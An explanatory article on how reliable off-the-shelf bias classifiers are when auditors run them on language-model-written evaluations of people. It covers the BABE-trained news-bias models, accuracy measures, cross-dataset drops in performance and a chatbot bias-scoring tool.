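# How reliable are off-the-shelf bias classifiers on reports written by language models?

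## What is a bias-detection classifier, and why run one on model-written reports?

A bias-detection classifier, or bias classifier, is a trained model that gives a piece of text a score or label for bias. Most existing classifiers were trained on news sentences, web comments or reviews. Auditors now also run them on evaluative text (writing that assesses a person) produced by language models, such as reference letters, reports on job candidates, summaries of care records and feedback on staff.

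Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, notes that documentation is the most time-consuming task in health and long-term care, and that a single record can span decades and be too long for any practitioner to read. Services in the US and UK therefore use language models to condense case notes into short summaries. Care managers form an impression of a person's needs from what those summaries emphasise. If a model plays down women's illnesses and spells out men's, women may get less care, and nobody who reads one summary at a time is likely to notice. Finding the pattern requires comparing many summaries, and a classifier looks like a quick way to do that.

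### From text to label

The classifier converts a text into a number, usually between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning more of whatever its makers trained it to find. A person then picks a threshold, and every text that scores at or above it gets the label. With a threshold of 0.5, a sentence that scores 0.62 counts as biased and one that scores 0.48 does not. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) shows that 0.5 is a common choice in toxicity measurement. VADER, a rule-based sentiment tool, by contrast scores texts from −1 to 1. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), an early benchmark for bias in generated text, used those scores to label texts positive at 0.5 or above, negative at −0.5 or below, and neutral in between.

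A classifier's score is not always a probability, so 0.62 may not mean a 62% chance that the sentence is biased. The score from Perspective API, the best-known toxicity classifier, made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, can't be read that way. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and point out that its score does not correspond to how common toxic text is, how severe it is, or what share of annotators would agree. Researchers chose the score above which text counts as toxic study by study, often without reporting it. A lower threshold catches more of the biased sentences but also more of the harmless ones.

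### The audit pipeline

In an invented example, a recruitment firm has a language model write 40-sentence reports on job candidates, who belong to group A or group B. An auditor collects 100 sets of interview notes and prepares two versions of each, identical except that the name and pronouns indicate group A in one and group B in the other. Two inputs or texts that differ only in such markers are called a swapped pair. The model writes a report from each version, producing 200 reports with 8,000 sentences in total.

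From here on software does the work. It splits the reports into sentences and passes each sentence to the classifier alone, without the rest of the document, a practice known as sentence-level labelling. The auditor then counts the flagged sentences in each group's reports, or averages the scores, and compares:

share flagged for A = flagged sentences in A's reports ÷ all sentences in A's reports

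and likewise for B. If the two shares or averages hardly differ, the audit has produced a flat result, and many readers will take it to mean that the model treats the groups alike.

That reading has some support in how the field defines fairness. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) call a model fair to groups A and B, in terms of a scoring function S, when the expected score of its responses is the same for both: E[S(response to A)] = E[S(response to B)]. They add that other definitions are just as reasonable. The choice of S matters a lot, since the equation can hold for one scoring function and fail for another on the same reports.

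If the auditor compared reports on different real people, a gap in the scores might reflect real differences between them. Swapped pairs use the same notes, so a consistent gap must come from the model or the classifier. The method assumes that the reports should match. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, gives résumé summaries as a case where they should match, whatever the applicant's name or pronoun implies, and clinical advice as a case where a difference between the sexes may be legitimate.

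Rickman's study followed this procedure on real records. He began with free-text descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London local authority and used Meta's model Llama 3 to produce a gender-swapped version of each. Four language models then summarised both versions under six length settings, giving 29,616 summaries. Two off-the-shelf classifiers scored the summaries sentence by sentence, and a regression compared the male versions with the female ones. (Off-the-shelf means that the auditor uses a classifier as published, without retraining it or testing it on the text at hand. Rickman did run one check, on the original records, before he began.)

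Other studies use a different point of comparison. *Bias of AI-generated content* compared model-written news articles with matching articles from *The New York Times* or Reuters, using the average sentiment of the sentences about men or women in each article.

An auditor no longer has to build any of this by hand. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit meant for governance audits. The user supplies prompts and a connection to a language model. The toolkit checks the prompts for words that reveal a group, writes the swapped versions, collects the responses and runs ready-made toxicity, stereotype and sentiment classifiers on them.

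### Four families of classifier

The tools that auditors use as measures of bias come mostly from four families, and their makers had different targets in mind.

News-bias classifiers are meant to detect slanted wording in journalism. A standard source of training data is BABE, a set of 3,700 sentences from US news outlets that trained annotators labeled as biased or not (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022, *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*). The researchers used single sentences because almost all earlier models did, on the view that the sentence is the smallest meaningful unit from which one can build up to a whole document. An auditor who adds up sentence labels to assess a report relies on the same view.

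Toxicity classifiers are meant to detect abuse. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. That definition is better suited to comments on a newspaper article than to a reference letter.

Sentiment classifiers are meant to detect whether the overall tone of a text is positive or negative, no matter whom the text is about.

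Regard classifiers are meant to detect how a text makes a group of people look. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea because a text's sentiment doesn't always match how it portrays a group. In the paper's examples, XYZ stands for a member of a demographic group. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but shows positive regard for XYZ, while "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard.

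Regard is the only one of the four that began as a measure of bias between social groups. Toxicity and sentiment became bias measures when researchers started comparing average scores across groups, and news-bias classifiers come from the study of political slant. The four families are also not interchangeable. Rickman scored the same summaries with a regard classifier and with SiEBERT, a sentiment classifier, and found a correlation of 0.09 between the scores. As the summaries got longer, the regard scores became more positive and the sentiment scores more negative.

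### Why auditors use them

The main reason to use a classifier is that it is cheaper and faster than human labelling. The BABE annotators labelled about 40 sentences an hour at 15 euros an hour, and the labelling cost roughly 10,000 euros in total. At that pace, one person would need an hour to label a single report in the recruitment example and 200 hours to label all of them. With five annotators per sentence, as BABE had across its full set, the labelling would cost 15,000 euros. Perspective API was free and returned a score in about a tenth of a second, so it would score the same 8,000 sentences in under a quarter of an hour. This makes very large audits possible. Bouchard, for example, scored about 25,000 responses for each of 25 combinations of model and prompt set.

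Classifiers also need only the finished text, which outside auditors can nearly always collect from a commercial language model, even though they can seldom inspect its internals.

Classifiers also make an audit repeatable. Two people may disagree about a sentence, and one person may judge it differently on a second reading, but a classifier gives the same sentence the same score every time, provided the classifier itself hasn't changed. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without version numbers or a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which rescoring a well-known set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun an audit that depended on it. An auditor can avoid both problems by using a downloaded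 and stored model.

Finally, an off-the-shelf tool lets the auditor skip labelling. This is its most doubtful advantage, because without labels from the audited reports, the auditor can't tell how often the classifier is wrong about them. Bouchard advises users to check a classifier on samples from their own domain before treating its output as true.

### How to express accuracy

Such a check needs a gold sample, meaning sentences or reports from the audited material that trained people have labelled. The counts below come from an invented example, unrelated to the recruitment firm, in which a classifier is run on 200 labelled sentences.

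| | Classifier flags | Classifier does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say biased | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| People say unbiased | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of biased sentences that the classifier flags, here 30 of 40 (75%). *Specificity* is the share of unbiased sentences that it does not flag, here 140 of 160 (87.5%). *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 30 of 50 (60%). Precision depends heavily on how common biased sentences are. If half of the 200 sentences were biased, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 86%.

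The *F1 score* combines precision and sensitivity into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Computing the same score for the unbiased class, with "unbiased" as the thing to find, gives 0.90 here. *Macro-F1* is the average of the two scores, about 0.79. It gives both classes equal weight however rare one of them is, so a classifier can't score well by ignoring the rare class. A classifier that never flagged anything would label about 80% of these sentences correctly, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44. The best model that Spinde and colleagues trained on BABE reached a macro-F1 of 0.804. You can't tell from that figure alone how the errors divide between missed bias and false alarms, and an auditor who compares totals needs to know both.

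All of these measures take the human labels as correct. *Krippendorff's alpha* measures how far the people who produced the labels agree with one another:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose the table compared two human annotators instead of people and a classifier. They would disagree on 30 of the 200 sentences, or 15%. Two labels drawn at random from their pooled answers would disagree about 35% of the time, so alpha would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.57. Alpha for BABE's bias labels was 0.40, which means that trained annotators disagreed 60% as often as they would by chance. Crowd workers who labeled an earlier version of part of the data had reached only 0.21.

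### Three things called bias

Accuracy figures also leave open what the annotators were looking for, and the word "bias" covers at least three different things in this literature.

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of bias. *Lexical bias* lies in the choice of words. If a report says a candidate "whined about" the workload, where "raised" would do, an editor can remove the bias by changing the verb. Readers can usually spot lexical bias from the sentence alone. *Informational bias* lies in which facts a text includes or leaves out. A report might mention, accurately and neutrally, that the candidate is going through a divorce. Whether that sentence is slanted depends on what the report is for and what else it contains. When Fan and colleagues had annotators mark both kinds in 300 news articles, 72% of the 1,727 marked passages were informational.

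*Group disparity* is a systematic difference between the texts written about two groups. Gallegos and colleagues define a similar concept, social bias, as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. A disparity can consist of loaded words or selected facts, but each text may be unobjectionable on its own. In a typical case, described in the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Kaplan and colleagues found that recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5 described men with more terms for assertiveness, independence and achievement, and women with more communal language. Calling someone warm and supportive is a compliment, so a letter that does so is not biased on its face.

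Rickman's care summaries contain starker examples. Given records that differed only in gender, Google's model Gemma wrote that a man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and that a woman had had "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man had a "complex medical history" and the woman was a 78-year-old lady living alone in a town house. None of these sentences contains a loaded word, and a classifier that processes them one at a time can't compare the man's summary with the woman's.

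## What have the available classifiers learned to call biased, and does it carry over to other text?

A news-bias classifier learns what to call biased from sentences that people have labeled, rather than from an explicit definition. What it flags in a care summary or a candidate report therefore depends on which sentences its makers chose and what they asked the annotators to mark.

### The training sentences

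Three published news-bias classifiers, d4data/bias-detection-model, DA-RoBERTa and bias-detector, were trained on data from two related datasets, MBIC and BABE. MBIC, the older one, has 1,700 sentences from about 1,000 news articles, each labelled by ten crowd workers. For BABE, Spinde and colleagues had the same sentences relabelled by trained annotators and added 2,000 new ones.

BABE is not a random sample of news. The researchers picked 12 disputed topics and searched 14 US news sites, from left-wing to right-wing, for articles about them published between January 2017 and June 2020. They then chose sentences from these articles by hand. They used American outlets because the country's politics had become so polarised, and they wanted biased sentences to outnumber neutral ones. About half of the sentences were labelled biased and half neutral. Whole news articles contain much less bias.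 Fan and colleagues marked lexical and informational bias in 300 articles to create BASIL. Menzner and Leidner (2024), in *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization*, count 1,727 biased sentences among its 7,984, or a little over one in five.

BABE stands for "Bias Annotations By Experts". The experts were master's students with backgrounds in subjects such as data science and psychology. They learned to tell biased wording from language that is merely polarising, and to put their own politics aside. For each sentence, they marked the words or phrases that made it biased before judging the sentence as a whole. For the first three weeks they met weekly to discuss their decisions, and the researchers kept a label only if the annotator could explain it. The researchers discarded one annotator's work because the annotator could not explain the labels.

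Spinde and colleagues designed BABE to capture only lexical bias, not bias by omission, so a classifier trained on it learns to detect loaded words but not omitted facts.

Even trained annotators often disagreed about which sentences were biased. The two labels were almost equally common, so an alpha of 0.40 means that two annotators gave different answers on roughly 30% of the sentences, on average. The majority of five decided the final label, so the model is trained on the same label whether the annotators split three to two or all agreed.

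Who labels the training data also affects what a classifier learns to call biased. MBIC's crowd workers called 60% of the 1,700 sentences it shares with BABE biased, while BABE's trained annotators called only 44% biased. The crowd workers also marked more than twice as many words as biased (3,283 against 1,530). A classifier trained on MBIC therefore learns a looser notion of bias than one trained on BABE, even though many of the sentences are the same.

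The vocabulary is typical of American political news. *Dbias* (Raza, Reji and Ding, 2022) reports "radical", "racist", "slammed", "right-wing" and "rage-tweeting" among the most prominent biased words in its version of MBIC. Menzner and Leidner sorted a sample of 133 biased sentences, most of them from BABE, into 27 types of bias. Word choice was the largest type with 53 sentences, and political bias came second with 25. Only three sentences fell under discriminatory bias, which covers stereotypes and prejudice about social groups and is the type an auditor of candidate reports cares about most.

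Reference letters and care summaries seldom use loaded words such as "slam." A manager who thinks little of an employee is more likely to write "would benefit from closer supervision," and a model trained on BABE learns little about sentences of that kind.

### Three published models

All three classifiers start from a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. BERT, the best known of the small ones, was trained on a large body of English text to fill in hidden words. RoBERTa has much the same design but was trained on more data, and DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT. Researchers turn one of these models into a bias classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled sentences.

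The d4data model is a DistilBERT that Reji and Raza fine-tuned on MBIC, listed as "MBAD Data" on their model card. According to the card, the model correctly classifies 76.97% of its training sentences but only 62.00% of the validation sentences, which it was not trained on. A gap that wide usually means a model has partly memorised its examples. If the validation sentences have the same mix of labels as MBIC as a whole, labelling every sentence "biased" would score about 60%. Even so, the model's page has recorded 19,440 downloads in a single month.

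In the accompanying paper, Raza and colleagues report better results than those on the model card, with an F1 score of about 0.75 and an accuracy of nearly 78%. They don't explain the difference, but duplicated sentences may be one reason. They describe the data as 17,000 annotated sentences, but MBIC has 1,700 sentences with ten annotators each, so the 17,000 are probably individual annotations. If a random split put copies of the same sentence into both the training and the test data, the model was partly tested on sentences it was trained on.

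Raza and colleagues also write that their package can handle any type of text if the user first trains it on text from that domain. Someone who downloads the model and runs it unchanged on care summaries has not done that training.

*A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News* (Krieger, Spinde and colleagues, 2022) describes DA-RoBERTa ("DA" for domain-adaptive). Before fine-tuning RoBERTa on BABE, the researchers trained it on 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each made up of a sentence that broke the encyclopedia's neutrality rule and a neutral rewrite. This extra training raised the F1 score from 0.799 to 0.814, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.049).

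Some of the Wikipedia pairs deal with assumptions about gender or race, so this model was trained on some examples of bias against social groups. But Krieger and colleagues tested it only on BABE, so it is unclear whether it can detect such bias. They describe their models as trained only to identify slanted sentences in news coverage.

The third model, bias-detector, is simpler and has the highest published score. *To Bias or Not to Bias* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2025) skips the Wikipedia training and fine-tunes an ordinary RoBERTa on BABE. It reports a macro-F1 of 0.926 in five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. DA-RoBERTa scored 0.836 in the same test.

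The 0.926 may be too high. In proper cross-validation, researchers train a fresh model for each part of the data and leave that part out of its training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fine-tuned bias-detector on the full BABE dataset and then evaluated both models, so it's unclear whether the test sentences were also in its training data. When Ghosh tested the published model again in a later study, its macro-F1 on a BABE test set was 0.852. That is still a good score for this task, but it implies about twice the error rate of 0.926.

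### The words behind right and wrong flags

The later study, Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, appeared in December 2025 and examined which words made bias-detector and DA-RoBERTa flag a sentence. It used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the words of the sentence. SHAP hides words in many combinations and records how the score changes when a given word comes back. The word's SHAP value is a weighted average of those changes:

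SHAP value of a word = weighted average, over all sets of other visible words, of (score with the word − score without it)

Suppose only two words in a sentence affect the model's score, "boasted" and "Tuesday". The model gives the sentence 0.10 with both words hidden, 0.60 with only "boasted" visible, 0.05 with only "Tuesday" visible and 0.65 with both visible. Adding "boasted" raises the score by 0.50 when "Tuesday" is hidden and by 0.60 when it is visible, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.55. Adding "Tuesday" lowers the score by 0.05 when "boasted" is hidden and raises it by 0.05 when it is visible, so its SHAP value is 0. The two values add up to 0.55, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.65.

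On BABE sentences, the words with the largest values for bias-detector included "boasted", "bloated", "dubious", "antisemitic" and "skeptics". For DA-RoBERTa they included "heartlessness", "flippantly", "lashed", "antisemitic" and "dubious". Evaluative and emotional language dominated the 100 most influential words of both models. The annotators had marked this kind of lexical bias, so in that sense the training worked.

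False alarms, where a classifier flags a neutral sentence, are more informative for an auditor than correct flags. In bias-detector, much the same kinds of words drove both, and their average influence was stronger in the false alarms. The model was also confident in them, with an average score of 0.80. The word "illegal" raised the score both in biased sentences and in sentences that only reported on something illegal. DA-RoBERTa had similar trouble with "claims", but it was less confident in its false alarms, with an average score of 0.67.

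Intensifiers such as "highly" and "very" also raised bias-detector's score in false alarms. These words are common in assessments of people, as in "highly organised" and "very reliable". Their SHAP values were small, about 0.06 each, so one "very" is unlikely to get a sentence flagged. But if a language model uses more intensifiers when praising one group than another, the classifier may score some of that difference as bias, even where the annotators would have read it only as enthusiasm.

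Ghosh concludes that bias-detector systematically flags too much neutral journalism. The counts give a different picture. The published accuracy, precision and recall of both models fit a test set of 1,000 sentences, of which 559 were biased and 441 were not:

| | bias-detector | DA-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sentences flagged | 448 of 559 (80%) | 394 of 559 (70%) |
| Biased sentences missed | 111 | 165 |
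| Unbiased sentences flagged | 37 of 441 (8%) | 12 of 441 (3%) |

Both models had far more misses (biased sentences left unflagged) than false alarms (neutral sentences flagged), three times as many for bias-detector and almost fourteen times as many for DA-RoBERTa. Ghosh gives false-positive rates of 15.6% and 5.7%, but these are shares of the sentences sampled for the SHAP analysis, a sample that left out most of the neutral ones. The analysis covered correct flags, false alarms and neutral sentences correctly left unflagged, but not misses, so it provides the least evidence about the most common type of error.

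The new counts also contradict an earlier claim by Ghosh and colleagues that DA-RoBERTa is oversensitive to political terms and produces many false alarms, while bias-detector takes context into account. They based this on attention maps of single sentences, which show how much weight a model gives each word. One map was of a neutral sentence containing "Democratic socialism" that DA-RoBERTa had wrongly flagged. The new counts are much better evidence because they cover hundreds of sentences. On the full test set, DA-RoBERTa produced only a third as many false alarms as bias-detector.

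Word-level explanations need some care. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, distinguish plausible explanations, which highlight the words a human expert would pick, from faithful ones, which highlight the words the model really used. They fine-tuned four BERT and RoBERTa models on BABE and found that the match between the highlighted words and the experts' choices depended heavily on the explanation method and the model. They tested attention-based methods, not SHAP, which at least measures each word's effect on the output. But SHAP values for single words can mislead too. In bias-detector's false alarms, several of the most influential words, such as "said" and "Tuesday", pushed the score down, but the model still flagged the sentences. Ghosh suspects that combinations of words were responsible, which a list of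 single words can't show.

### From one news dataset to another

All the scores so far come from BABE sentences, which resemble the training data in topic, period and style. A harder test is to train a model on BABE and run it on text that other people collected and labelled. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun, 2026) does this with BASIL.

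BASIL also consists of American political news. Its articles come in groups of three, one each from *The New York Times*, Fox News and the Huffington Post, all covering the same event. The annotators marked passages rather than whole sentences, so Fahs and colleagues counted a sentence as biased if it contained at least one marked passage.

The study fine-tuned four models on 80% of BABE, setting aside a tenth of that portion to choose the best version of each model. For efficiency, it kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones. It then tested each model on the remaining 20% of BABE and, without further training, on BASIL.

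The researchers also tested four "zero-shot" models, which had not been trained on sentences labelled for bias. These models had been trained on the more general task of predicting whether one statement follows from another. The researchers gave each model a news sentence and two statements, "This example is biased" and "This example is not biased", and took whichever statement the model rated more likely to follow. This approach may appeal to an auditor without labelled data, since it seems to work for any label that can be put into words.

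| Model | Macro-F1 on BABE | Macro-F1 on BASIL | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.70 | −15 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.62 | −16 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.61 | −17 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.54 | −21 |
| RoBERTa, zero-shot | 0.63 | 0.54 | −9 |
| DeBERTa-v3, zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.47 | −3 |
| DistilBERT, zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.32 | −18 |
| BART, zero-shot | 0.49 | 0.24 | −25 |

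Every fine-tuned model lost between 15 and 21 points. RoBERTa came first and DeBERTa-v3 came last on both datasets, even though DeBERTa-v3 is the largest of the four. Fahs and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may benefit from the large amount of news in its original training data and that DeBERTa-v3 may have needed different training settings, but they tested neither idea.

A little over a fifth of BASIL's sentences are biased, so flipping a coin for each sentence would give a macro-F1 of about 0.46. Flagging nothing would give 0.44, and flagging everything would give 0.18. After fine-tuning, DeBERTa-v3 scored 0.54, only 0.08 better than the coin flip. RoBERTa scored 0.70, so it had clearly kept some of its ability to detect bias.

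Three of the zero-shot models did no better than chance even on BABE. On BASIL, DistilBERT and BART scored well below chance, which Fahs and colleagues take as a sign that the two models gave almost every sentence the same label. That label must have been "biased", since a model that flagged almost nothing would have scored about 0.44. The zero-shot models may have failed because they judge what a sentence asserts, which loaded wording does not change. The researchers tried only one wording of the statements and no chatbot-style language models, so the result does not rule out asking a current language model to judge bias.

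Fahs and colleagues warn against attributing the loss of 15 to 21 points solely to unfamiliar text, because three things changed at once. The articles, events and topics were different. The definition of bias was wider, since BASIL also counts informational bias, which BABE's annotators were not looking for. And turning marked passages into sentence labels may have introduced errors. Nobody knows how much each change contributed. The researchers also used only one data split and one random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little.

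The lower share of biased sentences in BASIL probably also contributed to RoBERTa's drop. A classifier that gets 85% of biased sentences and 85% of unbiased sentences right on both datasets would have a macro-F1 of 0.85 on BABE but only about 0.80 on BASIL, because false alarms make up a larger share of the sentences it flags when fewer sentences are biased. So about a third of RoBERTa's drop could occur without the model getting any worse at judging a sentence.

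Menzner and Leidner's older experiment suggests that BASIL is difficult whatever the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on text built from BABE. Its F1 score for biased sentences was 0.76 on BABE and 0.39 on BASIL, where seven in ten of its flags were wrong. A second copy fine-tuned on BASIL also scored only 0.39 there. If unfamiliar text had been the main problem, training on BASIL should have helped. More likely, much of what BASIL's annotators marked is hard for such a model to recognise, or they marked it inconsistently. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and each copy was trained on only 100 short constructed articles, so newer models may well do better.

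The researchers had trained all of these models for the purpose. *HierBias* (Li, Yan and Dong, 2026) reports a smaller drop for the published bias-detector, from 0.831 on BABE to 0.738 on BASIL. The size of the drop evidently depends on the model and the test. Fahs and colleagues conclude that a score on BABE is a poor guide to how well a model finds bias under another definition, and that conclusion does not depend on the exact size of the drop.

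### Outside the news

Reports on people differ from BABE more than BASIL does. They aren't journalism, they seldom deal with politics, and the ones audited here are written by language models. Evidence from outside the news is thin, but one small study covers text that is more like a report. *Investigating transformer models for textual bias detection* (Donald, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Galway, examines AI documentation cards, which are short structured documents that describe what a model or dataset is for, how its makers built it and what its limits are.

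Donald and colleagues fine-tuned four small transformers, which classified between 77% and 81% of BABE sentences correctly. They had no labelled data for documentation cards, so they asked ChatGPT to write 50 biased and 50 unbiased comments for each of two business settings. Models trained and tested on these comments scored between 91% and 100%. They attribute this to stylistic patterns in ChatGPT's writing that other transformers easily learn. An auditor who tests a classifier on biased sentences written by a chatbot may therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

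For a more realistic test, they searched about 800 cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, for words such as "bias", "stereotypes" and "underrepresent". Many cards repeated the same statements, which left 69 different sentences. Annotators judged 41 of them biased and 28 unbiased, and an extra annotator settled 17 disputed cases.

The models scored around 80% on news, but without any training on real cards they got only 52% to 65% of these sentences right. Answering "biased" every time would have scored 59%. The best model beat that by four sentences, and three of the eight combinations of model and business setting fell below it, so the models were of almost no practical use on these sentences.

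The models improved a lot when Donald and colleagues trained them further on 80% of the card sentences. Most then got about 86% right, which the researchers present as evidence for training in stages, first on news, then on synthetic text, then on the cards themselves. But the remaining fifth of the 69 sentences is only 14, so 86% means 12 correct, and the best result, 93%, means 13. That result came from RoBERTa, which the researchers had not trained on BABE because fine-tuning on news had made it worse on the cards. With so few sentences this could be chance, but it suggests that training on news labels may sometimes make a classifier less accurate on other text.

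An auditor can't use the study to predict how classifiers will perform on reference letters, because documentation cards describe software and data rather than people, and the keyword search favoured sentences that openly discuss bias. The study does show that a model can do well on BABE but, on a different kind of text, perform only about as well as one that always gives the same answer, even when that text contains many words like "stereotypes".

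The obvious next test is to have trained annotators label the sentences in model-written assessments of people, then count a news-bias classifier's errors. We know of no study that has done this. The closest work applies these classifiers to other generated text, including chatbot answers and news. *AutoJourn* (2026), for example, describes a system that runs bias-detector on news articles written by a language model and highlights suspect passages for an editor. The paper cites the tests on BABE as evidence that the classifier is reliable.

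The sensitivity and specificity of these classifiers on reports about people are therefore unknown. Even if they matched those on BABE, the flags would be much less trustworthy, because BABE was built so that about half its sentences would be biased. If 2% of the 8,000 sentences in the recruitment firm's reports contained loaded wording, that would be 160 sentences. At the error rates from Ghosh's test, bias-detector would flag 128 of them and nearly 660 harmless sentences, so about five out of every six flags would be false.

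## What do they report on text written by language models?

Researchers who run bias classifiers on generated text seldom have people label the same text, so their results show the classifier's output but not how often it is right. This problem is clearest in a small test of bias-detector on chatbot answers. Rickman's study of care summaries goes further because he also counted words and could compare the counts with the classifiers' scores.

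### A bias score for chatbots

*LLM BiasScope* (Ghosh and Werner, 2026) describes a web application that shows two chatbots' answers to the same prompt side by side. The application splits each answer into sentences and sends them to bias-detector, the RoBERTa model fine-tuned on BABE's news sentences. A sentence that scores above 0.5 counts as biased and goes to a second classifier, which labels the type of bias, such as political or racial. The user sees the share of biased sentences in each chatbot's answer, the average score and a chart of the types.

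As a demonstration, Ghosh and Werner compared a model from Meituan with one from MiniMax, chosen mainly because both were cheap to run. They ran each of three prompts three times. The table gives the average share of sentences that bias-detector flagged.

| Prompt | Meituan | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare advice | 2.6% | 0% |
| "What career is suitable for creative people?" | 10.6% | 0% |
| "Explain the causes of poverty." | 28.2% | 0% |

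Ghosh and Werner call this a small exploratory study and draw no strong conclusions from it. The right-hand column does not show that the chatbots are unbiased, though someone choosing a chatbot would probably read it that way.

How much a 0% tells us depends on the classifier's sensitivity. Suppose that MiniMax's nine answers had 100 sentences in all and that 10 of them were biased. (The published results give percentages without sentence counts.) If the classifier's errors are independent of one another, then:

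chance of no correct flag = (1 − sensitivity)^(number of biased sentences)

If the classifier's sensitivity is 80%, as on BABE, the chance that it misses all ten biased sentences is about one in ten million, so a result of 0% would be excellent evidence that the answers didn't contain that many. At a sensitivity of 20%, the chance is 11%. At 5%, it is 60%, which makes 0% the most likely result even though a tenth of the text is biased.

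Nobody has measured the detector's sensitivity on chatbot answers. The closest test in the paper used 24 sentences that the researchers put together by hand, and the detector's F1 score was 85%. With so few sentences, one more mistake would lower the accuracy by about four points. Hand-picked sentences also tend to be clearer cases than those in chatbot answers.

The results suggest that the error rates from BABE don't apply here. On BABE, bias-detector wrongly flagged 8.4% of the neutral sentences. At that rate, 100 neutral sentences would produce about eight flags, and the chance of getting none would be roughly 1 in 6,000. With 30 sentences, that chance would still be only 7%. Meituan's 2.6% on the healthcare prompt is also well below 8.4%. The most likely explanation is that the detector gives chatbot prose lower scores than news prose. That would reduce false alarms but probably also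 correct flags, since both require a sentence to score above the same threshold.

A chatbot can also score 0% by not answering. Ghosh and Werner point out that their system does not capture bias expressed through refusal or omission, so a model that systematically declines sensitive questions may look less biased than one that tries to answer them. An explanation of poverty that left out discrimination, or mentioned only discrimination, could also go unflagged if its wording was mild.

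The high figure is as hard to interpret as the zero. Poverty is the closest of the three subjects to the disputed political topics in BABE, and an answer about its causes is likely to contain words such as "exploitation" that also occur in slanted news. Subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax answered the same question and got no flags. The two models' answers differed in some way, but the difference could as easily be in tone, length or layout as in bias.

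The test script in the paper's appendix has a note beside each prompt predicting that "Model A should show more bias (gender/ethnicity stereotypes)". Model A is Meituan's, so the percentages agree with the prediction, but they don't confirm it. The prompts about careers and poverty don't mention gender or ethnicity, and bias-detector flags wording that resembles slanted news, whether or not it contains a stereotype.

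Ghosh and Werner acknowledge most of these limitations. They write that classifiers trained on datasets such as BABE may miss subtle or context-dependent bias, that scoring sentences one at a time restricts the context, and that automated scores can create an unwarranted sense of objectivity. According to the detector's model card, *bias-detector* by himel7 (Himel Ghosh's user name), the model may not generalise well to text other than news. A reader who looks only at a table entry of 0.00% will not see these caveats.

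### How Ghosh and Werner chose the detector

Ghosh and Werner chose bias-detector after testing four candidates, and their tests show how much the ranking of classifiers depends on the benchmark. The other three were two toxicity classifiers, toxic-bert and toxic-comment-model, and a hate-speech classifier made by Facebook. Ghosh and Werner ran all four on *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a set of 1,508 sentence pairs about stereotypes. Race is the largest category with 516 pairs, followed by gender with 262.

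In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other changes a few words to go against it. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) gives "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" as an example of a stereotypical sentence. The pairs are meant to measure bias in language models by counting how often a model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability. The ideal result is 50%, which means that the model favours neither kind of sentence. Ghosh and Werner instead tested how often a classifier gave the stereotypical sentence the higher bias score, so for them 100% would be ideal and guessing would achieve 50%.

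Toxic-bert scored highest, at 69.3%, or 1,045 pairs. The other three, including bias-detector, scored 57.3%, 49.7% and 37.9%. Bias-detector, the classifier that the application ended up using, was therefore at most seven points better than chance at telling a stereotype from its opposite. Ties may partly explain why one classifier scored as low as 37.9%, well below chance, because a pair counted as a failure when both sentences got the same score.

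Toxic-bert's lead doesn't prove that it recognises stereotypes either. The words that change within a pair are usually those that name the group, and the stereotypical sentence usually names a disadvantaged group. A toxicity classifier that reacts only to the group's name would therefore do well on this test.

For the second round, Ghosh and Werner took toxic-bert, bias-detector and DA-RoBERTa and tested them on 1,000 BABE sentences.

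| | F1 | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| bias-detector | 85.8% | 80.1% | 92.4% |
| DA-RoBERTa | 81.7% | 70.5% | 97.0% |
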